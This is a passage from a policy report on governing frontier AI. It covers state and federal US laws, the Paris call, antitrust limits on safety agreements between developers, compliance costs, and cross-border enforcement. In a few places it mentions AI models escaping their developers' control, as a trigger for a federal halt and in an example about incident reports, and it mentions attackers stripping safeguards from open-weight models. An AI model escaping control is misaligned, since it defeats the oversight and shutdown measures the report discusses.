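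California's law gives a developer 15 days to report a critical incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York allows 72 hours. A company that operates in both states will probably find it simplest to meet the shorter deadline everywhere, so one strict state can raise the standard in others without their agreement. For the same reason, developers would like Congress to replace the state laws with a single national law.

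Unlike the disclosure laws, Illinois requires someone outside the company to compare its conduct with its promises. But the value of an audit depends on the quality of the auditor. California's AB 1405 would help by requiring AI auditors to register with the state and giving the public a way to report misconduct. The two measures would work best together, because the California bill would supervise the auditors needed to meet the Illinois requirement.

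SB 813 would go further and let licensed verifiers certify developers. As in Ball's proposal, certification would give a developer a defence against some lawsuits, so a lenient verifier could leave victims worse off than without the law.

Connecticut's law is narrower. It protects whistleblowers and makes companies set up internal channels for reporting risks. This costs little and requires no technical expertise from the state. The law could also bring out the kind of warning that OpenAI's leaders missed in May, if employees trust the channels enough to use them.

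None of the laws in force lets a state order a developer to stop a dangerous training run without first going to court. A report published in California on 18 November 2026 covered mandatory standards, monitors and emergency shutdown orders, none of which are in SB 53. A shutdown power would be the largest change, because the state would need staff who could judge within hours whether an alarm was real.

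### The federal drafts

Congress had several competing proposals before it in late 2026, including a revised FRONTIER Act and a SAFE AI Act. Between them, the bipartisan proposals that Tam summarises would require independent audits, incident reports, tests before deployment, and ways to suspend or shut down dangerous systems. None had become law by late November, and any bill that doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027 will have to be reintroduced.

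Anthropic has drafted its own AI safety bill and shared it privately with members of Congress. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the framework behind the bill would cover only companies that train very large models and have either more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or more than $1 billion in yearly AI research spending. These companies would test their models for serious risks, publish safety plans and reports on new models, protect whistleblowers, and report major incidents to the Department of Commerce.

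The companies would write the safety plans, as they do in California. Outside evaluators registered with the Department would review each developer regularly. If an evaluator found an imminent risk of a kind listed in the bill, it would have to tell the Department within 72 hours. This would improve on the embedded evaluators' present contracts, because a developer couldn't keep such a finding from the government. Whether it works would depend on who selects and pays the evaluators.

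The power to halt a model is much narrower. The government could block a release or stop a model's use only if three conditions held together:

1. There is a foreseeable risk that the model will soon cause over $1 billion of damage, or kill or badly injure over 50 people.
2. That risk comes from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or the model's escape from its developer's control.
3. A federal judge in Washington agrees to the Department's request for a halt.

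No other federal agency could suspend the model. Baker Botts notes that no incident the laboratories have disclosed has caused damage on this scale. The bill's test is based on future risk rather than past damage, so the Department might still have been able to act on the Hugging Face break-in, but it would have had to convince a judge that much worse damage was likely soon.

Requiring a judge's approval would protect developers from a minister who wanted to punish a company for political reasons. This protection matters more since the Supreme Court let the president dismiss the heads of enforcement agencies. But a judge couldn't order a halt unless the Secretary of Commerce requested one. If the president didn't want a halt, the Secretary wouldn't request it, and the bill would stop every other federal agency from stepping in. The judge would also have to learn about a model from the company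 and the evaluators while the model was still running.

The bill would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, so it could replace Illinois's audits before they begin. One national rule would be easier to follow than several state ones, and it would reach developers wherever they are based. But state laws are the only binding rules American developers have now, and overriding them risks weakening oversight. Congress could reduce that risk by overriding a state law only where the federal rule is at least as strict and the federal regulator has started work.

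### Best practice and the Paris call

Britain has relied on expertise instead of legal duties. Its AI Security Institute tests models and helps develop methods for testing them. The UK government has announced an agreement with Australia under which the two countries' institutes will share what they learn about AI capabilities, exchange staff, and develop international best practice for testing. Best practice is voluntary, but a regulator can later make it compulsory. If Australia's new regulator did so with the tests that the two institutes develop, British expertise would have legal force in Australia before it had any in Britain.

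The Paris call for AI safety and security is also voluntary. Governments and companies signed it on 9 November 2026 at a meeting hosted by France's president, Emmanuel Macron. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but leaves out the company Sakana AI. The declaration remains open to new signatures.

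Some of its promises are specific. Developers promise to have ways of shutting down models they control, including during training and internal use, which is where the Hugging Face break-in began. Signatories will publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a common format and create a public repository for them. The text also mentions the danger that people will remove a model's safeguards after its release, a particular concern with open models, but it includes no remedy.

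Other promises depend on rules that may not exist. The signatories commit to strict compliance with safety standards "established or recognized by competent national authorities". This refers to real duties for a company operating in the EU, but requires nothing in a country with no such authority or standard. Developers will support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and they can disagree about when that is.

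*AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the French safety group CeSIA said the call lacks teeth, and that the call sets no common limits on risk. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) adds that the French presidency announced no timetable or penalties. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists verification among the matters that urgently need results, but doesn't say who would verify that a company can shut its models down.

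The United States and China, the countries with the most influence over frontier AI, didn't sign the text, though the American Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the discussion. Google and Meta didn't sign either, and BetaKit questions how effective the commitments can be without these governments and companies. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, stressed that countries could take different approaches to supervising models, according to Libnanews. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, plans to make AI a leading priority when his country chairs the G20 in 2027. The United States and China both belong to the G20, so this could at least bring them into the negotiations.

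## Competition law and the developers left outside an agreement

The White House Accord commits six rival companies to meet regularly and set safety standards together. Such meetings draw scrutiny under American competition law, or antitrust law, because firms have often used them to fix prices or divide up customers. The law also lets a company sue rivals that conspire to shut it out. But it can't force a developer to join a safety agreement, and a developer that stays outside may undo much of what the members achieve.

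### What the Sherman Act prohibits

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Almost every contract restrains somebody's trade, so the Supreme Court has long read the ban as covering only unreasonable restraints. Some agreements, such as those to fix prices or divide up customers, are illegal per se, which means that a plaintiff only has to prove that the firms made the agreement, and the court won't consider their reasons for it.

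Courts judge most other agreements under the rule of reason. The plaintiff must show that the agreement seriously harms competition. The firms can answer that it also helps competition, for instance by letting them offer something none could offer alone. The plaintiff can then reply that a less restrictive agreement would have brought the same benefit. Private plaintiffs who win collect three times their losses, and the Justice Department can prosecute the clearest cases as crimes.

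Under US antitrust law, safety doesn't automatically count as a benefit that can offset a loss of competition. The National Society of Professional Engineers once forbade its members to compete on price, arguing that cheap engineering would lead to dangerous buildings. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected this defence without asking whether it was true, because Congress had already chosen competition and only Congress could make an exception. An antitrust expert quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) cites this case and warns that if agencies let safety outweigh a loss of competition, they may have to weigh many other social goals too.

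| Agreement between developers | Automatically illegal? | Under the rule of reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing incident reports | No, unless it hides a deal on prices or output | Usually lawful if the reports keep to technical facts |
| Common tests | No, unless members use them to cut off rivals | Usually lawful if each company still decides when to release its models |
| A minimum safeguard | Probably not | Defensible if firms may do more, doubtful if it excludes rivals without good reason |
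| A joint pause | Quite possibly, as a limit on output | Hard to defend, because its main benefit is safety |

The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) said in 2014 that companies could share technical information about cyberattacks. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* argues that sharing incident reports and model weaknesses raises similar issues, but that sharing release dates and training spending is closer to what antitrust law prohibits. A safety report can also contain commercially sensitive details. For example, rivals could learn from a report that a model escaped during final testing that its launch is near. An independent body could remove such details before passing the report on.

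OpenAI and Anthropic have been negotiating a binding agreement to test each other's models, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026). It would cover only models already on sale, and each company would promise not to keep the other's data. These limits reduce the legal risk, but the first means that unreleased models would not be tested under the agreement.

A minimum safeguard can be defended on competition grounds. If customers can't tell a careful developer from a careless one, the careful developer can't win business by being careful. A standard that customers recognise would make that possible.

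A joint pause is much harder to defend. In *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, Felstead (2026) writes that a pause could be the most useful safety measure available, but that a court could readily see it as restricting output. Even under the rule of reason, the developers' best argument would be that competition makes them careless, which is close to the argument that failed for the engineers.

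### Carmakers that agreed to do less

In 1955 the American carmakers agreed to share patents on pollution controls without charging royalties. This appeared to serve the public, since Los Angeles had severe smog. In January 1969 the Justice Department sued the four main carmakers and their trade association. It alleged that they had used the programme to stop any one of them from getting ahead, and that none would install a new device before a date they had all agreed on.

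According to the US government, carmakers told California in 1964 that exhaust controls couldn't be ready before the 1967 models. After California approved devices from independent manufacturers, the carmakers said they could fit their own to the 1966 models. They settled the government's case in 1969 without admitting wrongdoing, so no court tested the evidence. The settlement was a consent decree that banned them from agreeing to delay pollution controls and restricted their joint statements to regulators about emission standards. Without the restriction on joint statements, regulators might have heard the same exaggeration from every firm.

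In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million over a similar agreement. Daimler also took part but avoided a fine by revealing the cartel. The companies' diesel cars cleaned their exhaust with a fluid called AdBlue. From 2009 to 2014 the companies agreed on the size of the tanks and how far a car should travel between refills, which assured each of them that no rival would clean its exhaust better than the law required. The Commission accepted some of their cooperation, telling them they could standardise the filler neck and develop dosing software together.

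A safety standard for AI should therefore set a minimum and leave every developer free to do more, or to do it sooner. A joint pause would differ in purpose from the agreements in the two car cases. The carmakers held back safeguards, whereas AI developers would hold back new capabilities so that safeguards could catch up. That difference is a good reason for legislators to allow a pause, but it may not persuade a court, because rivals would still be agreeing to slow innovation.

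Agreeing to stricter standards can also attract antitrust investigators. In 2019 Ford, Honda, BMW and Volkswagen accepted stricter emission limits in a deal with California, while the Trump administration was trying to loosen the national ones. The Justice Department opened an antitrust inquiry and dropped it about five months later. The companies had apparently done nothing illegal, but a cautious lawyer at an AI company would still consider the inquiry when advising on a safety agreement.

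### How firms have misused standards bodies

Even a lawful minimum standard can harm competition if one group controls its wording or interpretation. Hydrolevel, a small company, made a device that cut off a boiler's fuel when the water ran low. An executive of the market leader, McDonnell & Miller, was vice-chairman of the committee that interpreted the boiler code of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers. He and the committee's chairman helped draft a letter asking the society about devices like Hydrolevel's. The chairman wrote the society's reply, which implied that such devices were unsafe, and McDonnell & Miller's sales staff used it to discourage customers. In 1982 the Supreme Court held the society liable, although it had gained nothing from the scheme.

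Allied Tube made steel pipes for electrical wiring and faced new competition from plastic ones. In 1980 the National Fire Protection Association, whose code many governments copied into law, was about to approve the plastic pipes. Allied Tube and other steel companies recruited 230 people to join the association, paid their expenses and told them how to vote. The association rejected the plastic pipes by 394 votes to 390. In 1988 the Supreme Court refused to treat this as ordinary lobbying, which is exempt from antitrust law, because the steel companies had a commercial interest and had corrupted a private body's procedure.

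The steel companies also argued that burning plastic gave off poisonous fumes. A safety concern can be genuine and still help the company that raises it. *The “Safety” Cartel*, a commentary on AI and antitrust, similarly argues that a developer that helps to set a capability threshold gains influence over whether a rival's model can be released. An AI standards body could reduce this danger by having staff with no ties to developers decide questions of interpretation, publishing their answers and letting the affected company appeal.

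### Amodei's waiver and the replies

In his September essay, Amodei asked the government to mediate safety talks between developers, or at least make them possible. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* quotes him as saying that officials wouldn't need to take part but would have to issue a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

Three days later the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, said that "all of my alarm bells go off" when companies request both regulations and an exemption. He argued that such companies want barriers against challengers, and that asking for the exemption makes the request more suspicious. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* notes that he was giving a personal opinion and didn't name Anthropic. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's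 AI Strategy* (2026) reports that he has since opened an investigation into several leading AI companies and become a vice chair of the White House's AI task force.

Others thought a waiver was unnecessary. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, said his company was already discussing safety with Anthropic and Google without one. Jonathan Kanter, who headed the Justice Department's antitrust division under President Biden, said the law doesn't prohibit genuine work on safety. The division's current head, Stanley Woodward, offered to meet any developer with a concern, but said on 17 September that none had asked, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. These statements suggest that antitrust law was not the main obstacle to most safety talks, though it could still be the main one to a joint slowdown.

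Some companies seem to have wanted more than a narrow waiver. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption that would permit a coordinated slowdown. Earlier in the year, senators had secured a narrow exemption in the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*). PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Question AI Industry Push for Antitrust Waiver* describes resistance from legislators, regulators and smaller companies. On the Chamber of Commerce's panel in mid-November, almost nobody wanted Congress to create an exemption, although several experts wanted guidance.

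By then four subscribers to AI products had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (Elon Musk's AI company, also called xAI). Their proposed class action, filed on 18 September, accuses the companies of illegally agreeing to slow down. Its main evidence is that the heads of OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI publicly endorsed Amodei's essay on the day it appeared. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google And SpaceXAI Sued Over Alleged Deal* (2026), the complaint also cites a July statement signed by senior staff at several developers, which said that no company could slow down alone.

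The plaintiffs will have to prove an agreement, and a company can agree with an essay without promising to delay a model. Anthropic's later six-week delay is also weak evidence of an agreement, because the company announced it as its own decision. The plaintiffs accept that any company may slow down alone and that companies may jointly ask the government for regulation. They object only to competitors agreeing among themselves to slow down.

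### Five legal routes

Agency guidance is the quickest route. In December 2024, the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew the guidelines on cooperation between competitors that they had issued in 2000. Ferguson voted against the withdrawal, so his hostility to an exemption doesn't extend to guidance. The agencies began asking for views on a replacement in February 2026 and were still working on it in July, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026). One research group proposed a safe harbour for research partners with up to 25% of the market, but the three companies planning SAFA would very probably exceed that together.

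A company can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge a specific plan. In 2014 the department sent a favourable letter to a company that wanted to run a platform for sharing information about cyberattacks. A state or private plaintiff can still sue despite a letter or agency guidance, although a court may find the agencies' reasoning persuasive.

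The National Cooperative Research and Production Act gives more protection. It requires courts to judge qualifying joint research under the rule of reason, and can limit damages to the plaintiff's actual loss. In 2004 Congress extended similar protection to standards bodies with open and balanced procedures, but not to the firms that sit on their committees. The act excludes agreements to restrict output, so it wouldn't protect a pause. Felstead suggests amending it to allow restrictions that demonstrably reduce risk, last a limited time and are open to review.

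Congress could instead pass a full exemption, as it did in 2015 for sharing information about cyber threats. An exemption can still involve the government closely. In 2020 the emergency agency FEMA used the Defense Production Act to let medical suppliers coordinate during the pandemic. That act gives companies a defence against antitrust claims for what they do under a government-sponsored agreement, and federal officials must attend their meetings. This is close to what Amodei described, except that he thought officials would not need to attend.

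The last route is supervision by a regulator. In 1963 the Supreme Court let a Texas broker sue the New York Stock Exchange, which had ordered its members, without explanation, to cut their private telephone lines to him. No public agency could review that order. But in 1975 the Court dismissed a claim against the exchange's fixed commissions, which would normally be plain price-fixing, because the SEC had power over them. Informal approval gives much less protection. In 1940 the Court ruled that oil companies couldn't escape liability for price-fixing just because federal officials had known of their scheme and tolerated it. The White House Accord therefore probably gives its signatories little protection if they agree on something that the Sherman Act forbids.

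Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, believes that existing routes give developers more room to coordinate than the debate over a waiver suggests. He is probably right about incident reports, common tests and minimum safeguards. For a joint pause, the safest course is for a regulator to order it under a law, because companies that obey an order haven't made an agreement with each other.

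### Who can afford the standard

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, The Straits Times reports. He accepts that AI needs guardrails but says "a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver" shouldn't write them.

Part of this charge concerns costs. Suppose a standard costs every developer, whatever its size, $50 million a year for a security team, documentation and an audit, and that each developer would otherwise earn a profit of 15% of its revenue.

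| Annual revenue | Cost as a share of revenue | Profit without the standard | Profit with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50 billion | 0.1% | $7.5 billion | $7.45 billion |
| $5 billion | 1% | $750 million | $700 million |
| $500 million | 10% | $75 million | $25 million |
| $200 million | 25% | $30 million | –$20 million |

A developer needs revenue of at least $333 million to break even. If two developers with revenue of $200 million each closed and the largest developer won all their customers, it would gain $60 million in profit, more than the standard costs it. The largest developer would then be better off even if the standard made no model safer. That doesn't prove that large developers want a standard for this reason.

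Only fixed compliance costs, which don't grow with the company, create this problem. Monitoring that uses 20% of a developer's computing power burdens large and small developers about equally. Ferguson thinks the cost of building a competitive model is falling, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026). If so, a fixed compliance cost will make up a growing share of the cost of entering the market.

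Europe's data protection law offers some evidence that compliance can favour the largest firms. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg found in *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023) that websites used 15% fewer outside technology companies in the week after the law took effect in 2018, and that the market became more concentrated in Google's favour. But the number used per website had recovered by the end of the year.

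Size thresholds, like the revenue and research spending limits in Anthropic's framework, partly answer Gomez's charge by exempting small companies. They can also discourage growth. If the $50 million duty begins at revenue of $500 million, a developer with a 15% profit margin before the duty earns $75 million just below the threshold, and must reach revenue of $833 million to earn as much after crossing it. Phasing in the duty avoids this. If the cost rises by $10 million for every extra $100 million of revenue until it reaches $50 million, the developer's profit keeps rising as it grows.

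A more serious objection is that a small company can train a dangerous model. Giving every developer a cheap screening test, and imposing the full duties only on those whose models show dangerous abilities, would match duties to risk more closely than a revenue threshold.

Governments can also subsidise testing, using a levy on developers' revenue. If compliance costs ten developers $50 million each and their combined revenue is $100 billion, a levy of 0.5% would raise the full $500 million. The developer with revenue of $200 million would pay $1 million instead of $50 million. The subsidy can pay for audits and tests, but the small developer must still compete with larger rivals for security staff. It would also lose more from waiting for an overworked tester, because it may have only one model to sell.

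Open membership is the weakest of the three replies. Small firms can rarely spare experts for months of committee work, and Allied Tube could pack a meeting because anyone could join. Open membership helps only if the rules also limit the votes one group of companies can control and provide funding for smaller firms to take part.

### Developers that carry on as before

Climate economists use "leakage" to mean pollution moving to countries without limits. A safety agreement can leak in a similar way. Suppose four developers sign one and each reduces the risk it creates from 10 to 6 units, a total reduction of 16. A fifth stays out, attracts some of their customers, staff and investors, and trains more powerful models as a result. If its risk rises from 10 to 14, that cancels a quarter of the reduction. If it rises to 30, total risk is higher than it would have been without the agreement.

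Competition from outsiders protects consumers against a price cartel, because a cartel that charges too much loses customers. The same competition works against a safety agreement if customers prefer the faster product. An outsider can also narrow the members' lead. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, a leader with a close rival takes fewer precautions, so the members may relax the standard themselves.

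Copying is another form of leakage, since a developer can train a cheaper model on a better model's answers. Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) refers to reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were working together to stop Chinese companies from doing this. The Justice Department's acting antitrust chief at the time declined to discuss the case but said his staff monitored this kind of cooperation.

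Open-weight developers publish their models' weights, the files that make up the models. Anyone who downloads the files can run the model without supervision, remove its safeguards by further training and pass on the result. The developer can't monitor those users or recall the copies, so a standard that required every developer to monitor how people use its models would ban open weights. This would benefit companies that keep their weights secret.

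A fairer rule would require testing whether an open model is dangerous after a skilled attacker has removed its safeguards. The developer would have to keep the files private if it is, and could publish them otherwise. This rule would still restrict open developers more than others once models become capable enough, but the restriction would be based on the danger rather than on a competitor's business model.

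### Extending an agreement to the whole sector

Several European countries can make a wage agreement binding on employers who never signed it, so that an employer cannot undercut its competitors by leaving the employers' association. In Germany, the unions and employers who negotiated the agreement apply to the labour ministry, which can extend it to the whole sector if this is in the public interest and a committee of three union and three employer representatives approves. In France, extension helps to explain why collective agreements cover nearly all employees although only about one in ten belongs to a union.

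AI developers would negotiate a standard, and a regulator would decide whether to impose it on every developer that does business in the country. The standard would then bind even a company like Meta that refuses to join, so the signatories could accept stricter terms. American courts would probably insist that the regulator be able to change the standard, as they did for horse racing.

The signatories might write the agreement to suit themselves. In Germany, for example, an employers' association dominated by Deutsche Post agreed a high minimum wage with the union shortly before the company lost its monopoly on delivering letters at the start of 2008. The government extended the wage to all postal companies on the day the monopoly ended. A rival, PIN Group, soon became insolvent and blamed the wage. In 2010 Germany's highest administrative court struck down the extension because the ministry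 hadn't given competitors a proper chance to comment.

Research on wages suggests that this danger is common. Martins (2021), in *30,000 Minimum Wages*, found that employment in a Portuguese sector fell by about 2% in the four months after the government extended an agreement, and by more in small firms. Magruder (2012) found larger job losses in South Africa, mainly among small firms. A fixed safety cost could have a similar effect on small developers, though here some lost output might be worth accepting because the safety measures prevent harm to others. A regulator should hear from non-members before it extends a standard, and check that each expensive clause serves a safety purpose.

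### Making market access conditional

A government can also refuse to let a company sell in its market until it meets the standard, wherever the company is based. The 1988 Basel accord on bank capital, the money that shareholders lose before depositors do, shows how this can spread a standard across borders. Japanese banks operated with less capital than American ones, so they could lend more cheaply, and American banks didn't want stricter rules for themselves alone.

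In January 1987 the American and British authorities announced a common standard. Banks from other countries could expect to have to meet it if they wanted to expand in New York or London, the two most important financial centres. Japan joined the negotiations within months, and in July 1988 the central banks of twelve countries agreed on a minimum:

capital ÷ risk-weighted assets ≥ 8%.

The Basel accord weighted business loans at 100%, mortgages at 50% and most rich countries' government debt at 0%, so a bank needed $8 of capital for a $100 business loan, $4 for a $100 mortgage and nothing for those governments' bonds. Oatley and Nabors argue in *Redistributive Cooperation* (1998) that the United States used its financial power to push the costs of regulation onto foreign banks. This resembles the charge that an industry agreement on AI safety would act as a cartel.

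The accord spread to more than 100 countries, and the average capital ratio at large banks in the main participating countries rose from 9.3% in 1988 to 11.2% in 1996. Some of that rise would probably have happened anyway. Compliance was also partly cosmetic. Japan had won its banks the right to count 45% of their unrealised gains on shares as capital, and much of this capital vanished when share prices collapsed after 1989. A loan to a shaky company needed no more capital than a loan to a sound one, so banks could take more risk without breaking the rule. An AI standard that relied on one crude measure, such as the computing power used in training, would invite similar evasion.

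### What either remedy can do about Chinese developers

An extended agreement applies to a Chinese developer only where that developer does business. Since 1996, Germany has applied minimum wages in construction to foreign companies that send workers there. This is feasible because the building sites are in Germany. A Chinese developer, however, can sell to German customers while training its models in China, where German inspectors have no powers.

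Governments can also use market access to regulate training, by demanding evidence about it before they permit a sale. A developer will comply only if the market is worth more to it than compliance costs. If meeting the standard costs a Chinese developer 50 and its European sales earn it 20, it will leave Europe. If Europe, the United States and Japan impose the same condition and the three markets together earn it 80, it will comply. The Basel accord covered markets of this importance from the beginning, since large international banks could hardly operate without access to both New York and London. Chinese AI developers, however, have an enormous market at home.

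Neither remedy works well against open-weight models. A developer that gives its model away loses little when a government bans its sale, and people can still download the model. The government can forbid cloud companies and other businesses to run a dangerous model, which would stop most large-scale legal use, but it can't stop a criminal or a foreign army from running one on its own machines.

Neither remedy can control models that Chinese companies build for use only in China. Under the Basel accord, each country's supervisors checked their own banks, and supervisors in other countries largely trusted the results. A similar arrangement for AI would need China's government to inspect its developers and let outsiders verify some of the findings. Foreign evaluators would need the government's permission to enter a Chinese data centre and time how long a training run takes to stop.
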